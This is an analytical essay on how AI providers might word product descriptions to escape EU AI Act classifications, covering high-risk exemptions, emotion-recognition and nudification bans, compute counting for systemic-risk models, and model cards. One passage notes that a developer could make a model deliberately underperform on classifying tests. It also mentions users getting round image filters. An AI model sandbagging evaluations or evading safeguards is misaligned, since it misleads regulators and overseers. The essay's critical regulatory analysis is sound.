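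The profiling rule is harder for a provider to avoid by changing how it describes a system. The four conditions are purpose-based, since each depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The profiling rule is closer to a capability-based test, because it applies where the system "performs profiling". Intent still matters, because the legal definition of profiling includes the aim of evaluation, and the Commission tells providers to consider whether they intend the system to evaluate people. But a company would struggle to argue that a column headed "match: 87%" was not intended to evaluate people.

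Many real products will probably fall between the parser and the ranker. The searchable table, for example, has to show its results in some order. If a recruiter searches for Java programmers and the table lists them by date of application, the program is still organising them. If it lists them by how well they fit the search, it is ranking them, even if the manual calls it organising.

Even an unranked search may not qualify for the exemption. In another of the Commission's examples, recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and a tool searches online profiles and the agency's own CV databases for people who match. The Commission classifies the tool as high-risk because it generates a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the parser's table for "Java" and "five years" also gets a list of people who match. The difference may be that the sourcing tool selects the candidates, whereas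 the recruiter selects them when using the table, but the draft does not make this distinction clearly.

Inferred fields raise the profiling problem again. If the parser adds a "seniority" column and fills it by interpreting each applicant's job history, the program has placed people in a category to judge what they can do. That matches the Commission's description of profiling, even though the column looks like any other extracted data. It is unclear how far the concept reaches. The draft says that simply classifying people by age, sex or height need not be profiling, but it does find profiling in a system that assigns children to schools using facts such as their home address and whether a sibling already attends. If that counts, a filter that removes applicants without a degree might count too.

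If the company removes the score and the seniority column from its program and shows applications in order of arrival, "document parser" describes a real limit on what the program does. If it keeps the score and writes that the program does not evaluate applicants, that statement is false.

Avoision would take more ingenuity. The company could sell the plain parser and give customers a free spreadsheet that weights the columns and totals them for each applicant. The parser would not rank anyone, because the scoring would happen in the spreadsheet, which is not AI. The border-control example suggests that the Commission would treat the two as one high-risk system if the company intended customers to use them together. If customers build the spreadsheet themselves, the company's exemption looks much safer.

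### The assessment and the register

According to the Commission's draft, the assessment that Article 6(4) requires should describe the intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not perform profiling. The high-risk duties then apply to neither the provider nor deployers.

To claim the exemption, a provider must concede that its system has an Annex III use, whereas a provider that places its system outside the list has nothing to document or register. The draft's examples show how fine this distinction can be. A tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording is outside Annex III, but a tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list can fall inside it and need the exemption. When the classification is doubtful, the provider has a reason to place its system outside Annex III.

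In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish the Article 49(2) duty to register exempted systems and keep only the internal assessment. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept registration in the amending regulation of July 2026, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they deleted points 7 and 9 from the list of what an entry must contain, in Annex VIII, Section B.

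In the original Act, point 7 required a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the member states where it was available. The entry still has to describe the intended purpose and name the condition the provider relies on. A reader of the database will therefore learn that a CV tool "organises applications" and that its provider regards this as a preparatory task, but not why. The parser with the accurate manual and the ranking program with the misleading one could have identical entries. Without point 9, a national authority also cannot tell from the entry whether the system is available in its country.

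The amending regulation postponed the classification rules in Article 6 but not the registration rules in Article 49. This should make no practical difference, because providers cannot claim the exemption, and so have none to register, until Article 6 applies.

### The dispute over self-assessment

In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, argued that lobbying by large technology companies and member states had weakened the Act, leaving too much self-certification, weak oversight and far-reaching exceptions. Article 6(3) combines an exception with self-certification, since the company that would bear the cost of the high-risk duties decides whether they apply. This concern is based on companies' incentives, as there is no record yet of how they use the exemption.

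The main defence of self-assessment is proportionality. Annex III describes its uses broadly enough to catch software that hardly anyone would call dangerous. One of the Commission's examples of an exempted recruitment tool sends applicants a personalised email confirming that their application has arrived. If authorities had to approve every exemption in advance, they would spend much of their time on such products, and small companies would have to wait for permission to sell them. Self-assessment also has limits, including the narrow reading of the conditions, the exclusion of systems that profile people and an authority's power to reclassify a system and fine its provider.

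These are good reasons for letting providers make the first decision, but weaker reasons for removing the summary of grounds from the register. The European Union's regulation justifies the shorter entry partly on the basis that exempted systems do not pose a significant risk. But only the provider has decided that, and the summary would have helped others judge whether the provider was right. Removing the summary also saves providers little work, because they must still write the full assessment it would be based on.

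The field could have been useful even if companies had filled it with stock phrases, as many probably would have. A researcher could have compared a phrase such as "the system does not evaluate candidates" with the product's advertising, and a rejected applicant could have quoted it in a complaint.

The missing reasons may also affect later changes to the exemption. Under Article 6, as the European Commission reproduces it, the Commission may add or modify conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Providers have a strong incentive to supply evidence for a wider exemption. Evidence for a narrower one would have to come largely from authorities or outsiders. Authorities can see the assessments only by requesting them from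 providers, and outsiders can see which condition a provider chose but not its reasons.

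## Describing a system out of a legal definition or a prohibition

A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption still admits that it sells an AI system with a sensitive use. It would avoid more obligations by showing that its product is not an AI system at all, because then neither the high-risk duties nor the prohibitions would apply. Similarly, a component of a regulated product stays out of the high-risk category if it is not a "safety component", and a product avoids a ban if it falls outside the wording of Article 5. How much a provider's description can affect classification depends on whether the legal test is based on what the provider intends or what the product does.

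### Rule-based software and human advisers

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. The definition does not mention intended purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are final but not binding, base the decision on a system's "specific architecture and functionality". A provider therefore cannot take a neural network out of the definition by calling it "business logic" in a brochure. The description would be false, and anyone with access to the code could show that.

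"Rule-based" is a more promising label, because recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". Suppose a company trains a model on ten years of loan repayments and exports the result as a table of 300 if-then rules. The software it sells to banks only looks up results in that table, so the company calls it a rules engine. Under the guidelines, the software is probably still an AI system, because inference can take place during development and the elements of the definition need not all be present throughout the system's life. The rules also came from data, not solely from people.

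The company could make its case harder to refute by having an analyst read the table, round off the thresholds and adopt them as lending policy. Each rule would then have a human author of sorts. The word "solely" counts against this argument, but only the development records would distinguish the finished product from one whose rules came from experienced loan officers. If loan officers really do write the rules, the company has changed how its product works and the description is accurate.

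Software can fall within the definition even if people wrote its rules. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts expert systems as AI, and gives the example of early diagnostic programs that draw conclusions about a patient from knowledge supplied by doctors. It excludes "basic data processing", such as a database filter that finds last month's customers, because this involves no learning, reasoning or modelling. But it applies this distinction inconsistently. It lists search methods among the AI techniques but excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a classic search algorithm. It also presents diagnostic expert systems as a prominent example of AI, then later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The provider of a rule-based triage tool could therefore quote whichever passage supports the classification it wants.

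The exclusions for simple statistics leave more room for argument. A system falls outside the definition if a "basic statistical learning rule" could achieve its performance, as with a forecast that uses last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's. An inspector could check this by testing the average on the same data. But taken literally, the rule would also exclude a risk score that is no more accurate than an average, so a provider could avoid the Act because its product performs poorly.

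Another passage excludes systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The passage seems to be about software that makes calculations faster, since its examples are weather simulation and satellite bandwidth. But logistic regression is common in credit scoring, so a scorecard provider has an interest in reading the passage as an exemption for the technique itself. That reading fits poorly with Annex III, which lists credit scoring as a sensitive use.

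These exclusions respond to a concern that the definition would catch traditional software. Respondents to the Commission's consultation raised this concern and asked for more precise accounts of "inference" and "autonomy", according to the report *Relazione feedback consultazione Commissione UE su pratiche vietate* (2025).

A provider has less to gain from the "human veneer" that Yew and colleagues described, in which a person stands between the software and the decision. The guidelines exclude only systems designed to operate "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". Software that needs a person to enter data still has enough independence if it then produces an output that nobody exactly specified. One of the European Commission's examples of a recommendation is a suggested candidate to hire, whom people then evaluate. If the recommendation takes effect automatically,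 it becomes a decision. Human review therefore changes the type of output, but the software is an AI system either way. Whether human involvement can support an Article 6(3) exemption is a separate question.

### A safety component labelled as an efficiency aid

Under the European Union's amending regulation, Article 3(14) treats an AI component of a regulated product, such as a lift or gas boiler, as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent danger to people or property, or if its failure would cause such danger. The new Article 6(1a) excludes functions unrelated to safety, such as efficiency aids, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure could endanger health and safety.

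The European Commission's draft classification guidelines illustrate both parts of the definition of a safety component with an AI controller that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. The maker might market it as an efficiency aid and truthfully promise lower fuel bills in the manual. Saving fuel is not a safety function, so the controller's purpose does not make it a safety component, and Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it. But if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, the controller meets the other part of the definition, which covers the effects of failure. If the appliance also needs a third-party conformity assessment, the controller is high-risk, and the maker cannot change this by rewriting the manual.

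The manufacturer might change the classification by redesigning the appliance. The Commission's conclusion applies only if the product "is designed in a way that" a fault in the AI could lead to danger. If a separate mechanical cut-off closes the gas valve whatever the controller does, a fault might only leave the household without heating for an evening. The lower category would then reflect a real limit on the harm a fault could cause. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits needs no cut-off, because its errors cause only discomfort or higher bills.

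In the draft, the European Commission rates the provider's control over the purpose test as "high" and over the failure test as "lower". The evidence for purpose comes from instructions, technical documentation and promotional materials, and the evidence for failure comes from the system's architecture and the effects of its faults.

Wording can still have some influence on how "lower" control is classified. The provider will normally write the analysis of what can go wrong, and under the draft a failure has to be more than a "theoretical possibility". A provider could therefore describe a dangerous sensor error as theoretical. An engineer can test that claim by feeding the controller false readings, whereas nobody can test a statement about the provider's intentions this way. The draft also counts incorrect outputs, gradual drift, timing errors and problems with unexpected input as failures,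 so a provider cannot limit its analysis to crashes.

The draft predates the July 2026 amendment, and one difference in the new wording could matter. Article 3(14) covers "persons or property", but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. The provider of an optimiser for unstaffed equipment could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes the optimiser and Article 6(1b) does not bring it back, because a fault would wreck the equipment but hurt nobody. The likely reply is that preventing damage to property is a safety function under Article 3(14), so a system that can cause such damage is not confined to "non-safety related" aspects. The efficiency label is still more likely to avoid a high-risk classification here than in the boiler example.

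The purpose test also gives providers a reason to keep quiet about safety benefits. If the boiler company advertises that its controller detects dangerous combustion, the controller has a safety function even if the mechanical cut-off would make a fault harmless. A company that leaves this benefit out of its brochures and other documents has a better claim to the lower category.

In the draft's example, a lane-assistance system can be a safety component even though its provider intends it to improve the "user experience", because a malfunction might steer the car into a collision. But vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to systems under the laws listed there, which limits how much the label can change. The European Union has now moved machinery into Section B too. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery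 rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, so the classification will still matter for industrial robots, but the duties will come from a different law.

### Emotions, categories and scores

Providers face the largest penalties under Article 5. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, enforced by national authorities. A product that avoids a ban is usually still regulated, however. For example, emotion recognition outside work and education is a high-risk use under Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that a system outside the prohibitions may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

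The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret this ban. According to summaries by lawyers and journalists, the guidelines draw several distinctions that a provider could try to use.

A program that scores call-centre employees' moods from their voices falls under the ban. Its seller could rename the score "alertness", because physical states such as pain and tiredness do not count as emotions, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes. That is why a system that detects a driver's fatigue is permitted. The new name is accurate only if the program measures tiredness rather than anger or boredom. "Engagement" would be harder to judge, since a low score could mean that someone is sleepy or fed up.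 The training data would help to settle the question, particularly if labellers had to choose between "interested" and "annoyed".

The company could also sell a video version that counts smiles. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. The program would report that an employee smiled four times in an hour and leave the manager to draw the conclusion. Recital 18 limits this approach because it excludes the detection of expressions only where nobody uses it to infer emotions. The manual need not mention that use, but the approach is avoision if the company knows that managers treat the count as a measure of mood.

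Changing the system's input may work better than renaming it. Stevens & Bolton read the guidelines to mean that the ban does not cover emotion inference without biometric data. Under that reading, the company could avoid the ban by having its program transcribe the calls and analyse only the words, which would still tell the employer much the same about its staff. An inspector could confirm the change, so it is a real technical limit, but it may do little for the employee. The reading is also contestable, because the ban itself refers simply to inferring emotions, while the mention of biometric data comes from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system". A court might not accept that the definition narrows the ban.

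The company's last option is to change whose emotions it measures. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, customers' emotions fall outside the workplace ban. "Customer sentiment analysis" is therefore an accurate and permitted description if the program analyses only the customer's side of the call. If it analyses both sides but displays only the customer's score, the description is incomplete.

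The medical and safety exceptions depend on the reason for offering the system, so the provider's wording matters more. A provider might sell a stress monitor for office staff as a "wellbeing" tool and claim a medical reason. That claim looks weak, because wanting contented employees is not the same as treating an illness or preventing accidents. A more specific medical claim could also bring the product under medical device law.

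The Act bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. A provider could give the groups neutral names, such as "style segment B". The names would not matter if the system inferred ethnicity, but the provider could reply that it groups people by facial shape and that any match with ethnicity is accidental. The wording of the ban gives this reply some support, because it covers systems that categorise people "to deduce or infer" the characteristic. An authority would have to check how closely the groups match ethnicity and why the provider created them.

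Calling a social score a "reliability index" does less to avoid the ban, because the ban depends on consequences. It applies if a score based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics over time leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. A provider can still influence what counts as unrelated, for example by describing shopping habits as evidence of "tenancy reliability", which asserts a connection to a landlord's decision. It can also sell only the score and leave the consequences to its customers.

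Respondents to the Commission's consultation were particularly concerned about these three bans and wanted clearer guidance on them. The guidelines give many examples but are not binding. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment. The call-centre and scoring examples here are hypothetical, and the results are predictions.

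### A ban that looks past the description

The newest prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026, depends much less on the provider's wording. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's adopted text of Article 5(1a), a provider can break the ban in two ways by putting such a system on the market.

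Under the familiar purpose-based test, a system is illegal if its intended purpose is to generate this material. A second test applies whatever the purpose. If the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or functions make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, the system is banned unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse that comes to light.

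Suppose a company offers an image editor for fashion design and forbids nudity in its terms of service. A tester uploads a photograph of an adult volunteer, who has agreed to the test but not to any intimate image, and asks the editor to remove the clothes. If the editor would do this for anyone who asked, and no filter blocks the request, the product is prohibited. The company's statement about fashion design may be sincere, but whether the editor is prohibited depends on what it produces and which safeguards it has.

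This is a capability-based test with a defence, because a provider can keep a capable model if it adds effective safeguards. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the international association of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, stresses that the law is not a blanket ban on image generators. Recital 12 of the amending regulation leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to generate images, and it lists possible safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering the output.

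The same list includes "usage restrictions", so terms of service can still contribute. But the measures must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A clause that users ignore, or a box they tick to say that the person in the photograph has consented, would be unlikely to meet that standard. For systems intended to make intimate images with consent, the recital calls for means of reliably collecting and demonstrating that consent.

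Providers could also word their descriptions to exploit a few of the ban's other terms. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions, so a provider might call its app a cartoon generator. Under the recital, realism depends on whether the person's face, voice or body appears in a credible, lifelike way, which anyone can judge from the output. "Significant technical modification" is more open to dispute. The developer of a freely downloadable model could argue that users must retrain it before it produces the banned material, while critics might reply that the retraining takes an afternoon. Neither the article nor the recital specifies how much work is significant.

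A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so accidental generation does not count. That purpose depends on what the deployer was trying to do, regardless of the manual's wording.

This approach gives providers less certainty than a purpose-based test, under which a company can largely settle its category before launch by reading its own documents. Here the company has to test the product and decide whether the results are good enough. An image generator may refuse a request 999 times and comply once, and the regulation sets no threshold for when such an outcome counts as "reproducible". Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, but the state of the art changes, and users keep finding new ways around filters. A company that met the standard at launch may therefore have to keep improving its product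 to stay lawful.

With fines this high, a cautious provider may block too much, including medical images or ordinary swimwear. In April, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the planned ban but called for wording that excluded legitimate uses and for carefully designed liability. The final text partly meets these requests. Under its recital, virtual try-on and medical applications are permitted where they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented, and corrective measures are judged by what is reasonable for the particular system, including an open-source release. However, the Commission opened its consultation on draft guidelines only when the ban took effect, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från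 i dag* (2026).

The first days of the ban show little about how the test works. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta the day before how they were keeping such apps from spreading on their platforms. A site that openly offers to undress people in photographs is banned under the purpose-based test anyway, so its continued availability suggests a problem with enforcement rather than wording. The capability-based test matters more for general image generators, whose providers can truthfully say that they intended something else.

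Lawmakers could not simply copy this test into Article 6(2), which classifies the uses in Annex III. A prohibited image is recognisable as such, and a provider can train its system to refuse to make one, but whether a ranked list of people is high-risk depends on who uses it and why. Almost any capable assistant can foreseeably and repeatedly rank job applicants, so the same test would make most of them high-risk unless their providers blocked the task. An exclusion in the terms of service would no longer be enough, but blocking the task would also take a useful function away from people who want to sort a list of names for a harmless reason.

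## Model cards, compute figures and test results for general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, the heaviest duties for general-purpose AI models apply to those with "systemic risk", a class that depends on a model's capability rather than its stated purpose. A provider therefore cannot avoid these duties by writing that its model is only for drafting emails. But the provider produces most of the evidence about capability, including the compute figure, the benchmark scores and the model card, and has some choice over each of them.

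### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities"), or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

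The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a provider should estimate a model's training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can be long before the model is finished. The notification states the compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

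Article 52 lets the provider argue in the same notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good filters still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The duties continue while the Commission reviews the argument and end if the Commission accepts it. The provider must then notify again if the facts change substantially or if its information proves "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading".

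Providers will probably find it easier over time to argue that the presumption of systemic risk does not fit their models, because the compute threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP while the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least that much compute to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Many of those models will be well behind the leaders, and their providers may be right. The Commission would then have to judge each case largely on evidence that the provider selected.

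Raising the threshold would reduce the number of such cases. In an internal note, the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and the criteria for systemic risk a lower one, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

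### Counting the compute

Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training text that another model has written). They need not count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a "parent" model that a smaller one learns from.

Suppose a company trains a language model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. For a standard model of this kind, the guidelines accept the approximation *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *C* is compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

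6 × (1.0 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 10% below the threshold. However, 200 billion of the tokens are synthetic. A larger model with 400 billion parameters wrote 2 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes roughly 2 × *P*, about a third of the compute of training on one, so the compute total depends on which of these tokens the company counts.

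| What the company counts | Compute for synthetic data | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tokens it kept | 1.6 × 10²³ | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| All the tokens, including the discarded ones | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| None, because the data are public | 0 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |

If the data are private, only the second row is correct, because the company needed the discarded tokens to choose the best ones. A company that knows this and reports the first figure is making a false statement.

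The third row is harder to judge. The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. It makes no exception for a company that publishes its own synthetic data. Read literally, this would let the company avoid the presumption by publishing the data set, without changing the model. The Commission could reply that the general rule still covers compute the company spent on the model's capabilities. If the literal reading prevailed, publishing the data for this reason would be avoision.

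Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, leaves a wider gap. Yew and colleagues predicted that developers might use it to produce models just under the threshold that perform nearly as well as those above it. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the example took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, none of that counts towards the smaller model. But the Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it mentions that distillation can make models hard to tell apart. If the smaller model counted as a later version of its parent, it would already be in the systemic-risk class. It is more likely to be a separate model if it had its own pre-training run. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

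The same rule on versions prevents a provider from resetting the count by renaming an updated model. A different company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning by customers uses far less.

An honest estimate can also fall on either side of the threshold. Providers may choose their method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, so a reported 9.0 × 10²⁴ could correspond to a true figure of almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. One permitted method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. For 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 30 days, the total is about 1.03 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation but 9.7 × 10²⁴ at 38%. The provider must document such assumptions, so an authority can check them against the company's logs. Yew and colleagues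 note that training spread across many separate devices would be harder to measure, and could give a developer a reasonable excuse for not knowing that it had crossed the threshold.

Outsiders have much less information. When a developer reports neither a model's size nor the hardware it used, Epoch AI estimates the compute from benchmark performance. If the developer also publishes few benchmark scores, the compute is harder to estimate.

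*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A provider that had wrongly classified its model as not posing systemic risk would presumably not have received those questions.

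### Which tests and which version

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption has to show that its model is less capable than the leading ones. Yew and colleagues expect some providers to "benchmark shop", choosing tests on which the model looks unremarkable. The provider of a coding model could truthfully report average results in history and law. The researchers cite work on fairness metrics by Aïvodji and colleagues, who showed that a system can search automatically for a metric that justifies a given decision. Yew and colleagues give no example of a provider doing this to avoid systemic-risk status. A developer could also deliberately make a model underperform on the tests that count towards its classification.

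Developers have usually had the opposite incentive, since high scores attract customers. In April 2025, for example, Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. The ranked version was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one developers could download. The public version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

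Meta had disclosed in its announcement that the version was experimental, and told critics that it tries out many custom variants. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and changed the policy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) later reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release.

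The case shows that a published score can describe a different model from the one customers receive. A provider could make a model look weaker in the same way, by submitting results from an early version or from one without access to search and coding tools. The provider should expect questions about this, because the Commission's guidelines strongly advise it to report the model's expected tool use and context length (how much text it can process at once). But this advice only covers what to submit and doesn't require a particular set of tests.

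### "Preview", "experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Under the AI Act, labelling a release a "preview" has little effect. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model commercially for distribution or use in the EU. The Commission's examples include first access through a programming interface or a chatbot. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but it would be hard to apply that exclusion to a "preview" that paying customers can use.

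Calling a model "internal" does not determine whether the Act covers it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains that the Act may cover models that their developers never release to the public. The Commission includes models used in internal processes that are essential to a product for others or that affect people's rights.

Calling a model "open source" can have a larger effect, because providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from keeping technical documentation. Yew and colleagues warned of "open-washing", in which a company claims the exemption but keeps important parts of the model closed, and noted that the Act did not define a free and open-source licence. The guidelines, published shortly afterwards, partly address this concern. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires large customers to obtain a separate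 licence, whatever the company calls it.

How a company labels its model has mattered more for the safety documents it publishes voluntarily. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the longer form of a model card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". A month later, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card.

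That is a reasonable argument for lighter testing, but OpenAI had not used the phrase consistently. Two months earlier, in the first version of its GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI had also written that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, a description it later removed. GPT-4.5 was its largest model at the time and still received a full system card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. The company told TechCrunch that it had already done safety and adversarial testing and would publish a card when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a short card, which outside experts criticised for leaving out important safety details. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that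 it was meeting its commitments.

Each company gave the label as its reason for publishing nothing at launch, so the connection between the label and the missing document comes from the companies' own explanations. One company omitted the document and the other delayed it. The evidence does not show that either company chose the label to avoid publishing, or that it was hiding a known danger.

### "Frontier" in US state law

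California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, has since given the word "frontier" a legal meaning. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

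Under SB 53, a company cannot decide that a model is "not a frontier model" if its compute exceeds the threshold. But outsiders usually do not know the compute, so they cannot easily tell whether a missing report is a breach. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, but does not address synthetic data in as much detail as the Commission does. Its threshold is ten times the EU's, so the model in the worked example would fall outside the law under any method of counting.

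A release label might still help a developer in California, where the law does not treat a model as deployed if the developer gives it to outsiders primarily for development or evaluation. A company could describe a limited preview that way. The description would be accurate if a few dozen testers were using the preview to report faults, but much less convincing if millions of people were using it in their work.

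New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distilling them cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

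### Companies' own risk levels

Large developers also assign their models to risk levels that they define themselves. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds such as "High" for dangerous capabilities. A higher level commits the developer to stronger safeguards, so it has an incentive to choose a lower one, much like a provider under the AI Act. In some documented cases, developers have nevertheless chosen the higher level.

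When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes stronger protection against theft of the model and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but chose that level because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

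OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with a browser and other tools. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These decisions show that companies that classify their own models do not always choose the lowest available category. Both companies had reasons beyond caution, since a wrong low rating could have damaged their reputations and a high rating also advertises a powerful product. They also set the levels themselves and could change them. A provider under the AI Act that chose the high-risk category when in doubt would take on legal duties and gain little publicity.

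A developer can classify a model cautiously and still face a dispute over which safeguards that classification requires, as OpenAI did in February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It did not believe that this model could, and maintained that it had complied with the law.

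The allegation, though not a finding of a breach, shows how a private framework can acquire legal weight once a law requires a company to follow what it has published. The company then has a reason to make the framework vaguer or add conditions that few models meet.

### How complete model cards are

The largest study of model cards, by Liang and colleagues (2024), looked well beyond frontier models, analysing 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fewer than half of the models on the platform had a card. About 74% of the cards had a completed section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. The sections that would help a buyer or an authority judge a model's proper use were therefore among those most often missing. Many of these cards come from students, hobbyists and small teams, so the gaps are more likely due to lack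 of time than to an attempt to avoid regulation.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about matters such as training data, compute, risks and use. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, compared with 58 in 2024. The researchers changed the indicators and added companies that tended to disclose less, so the fall does not reliably measure a decline in openness. The differences between companies are more informative. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, so extensive disclosure is possible for a commercial developer.

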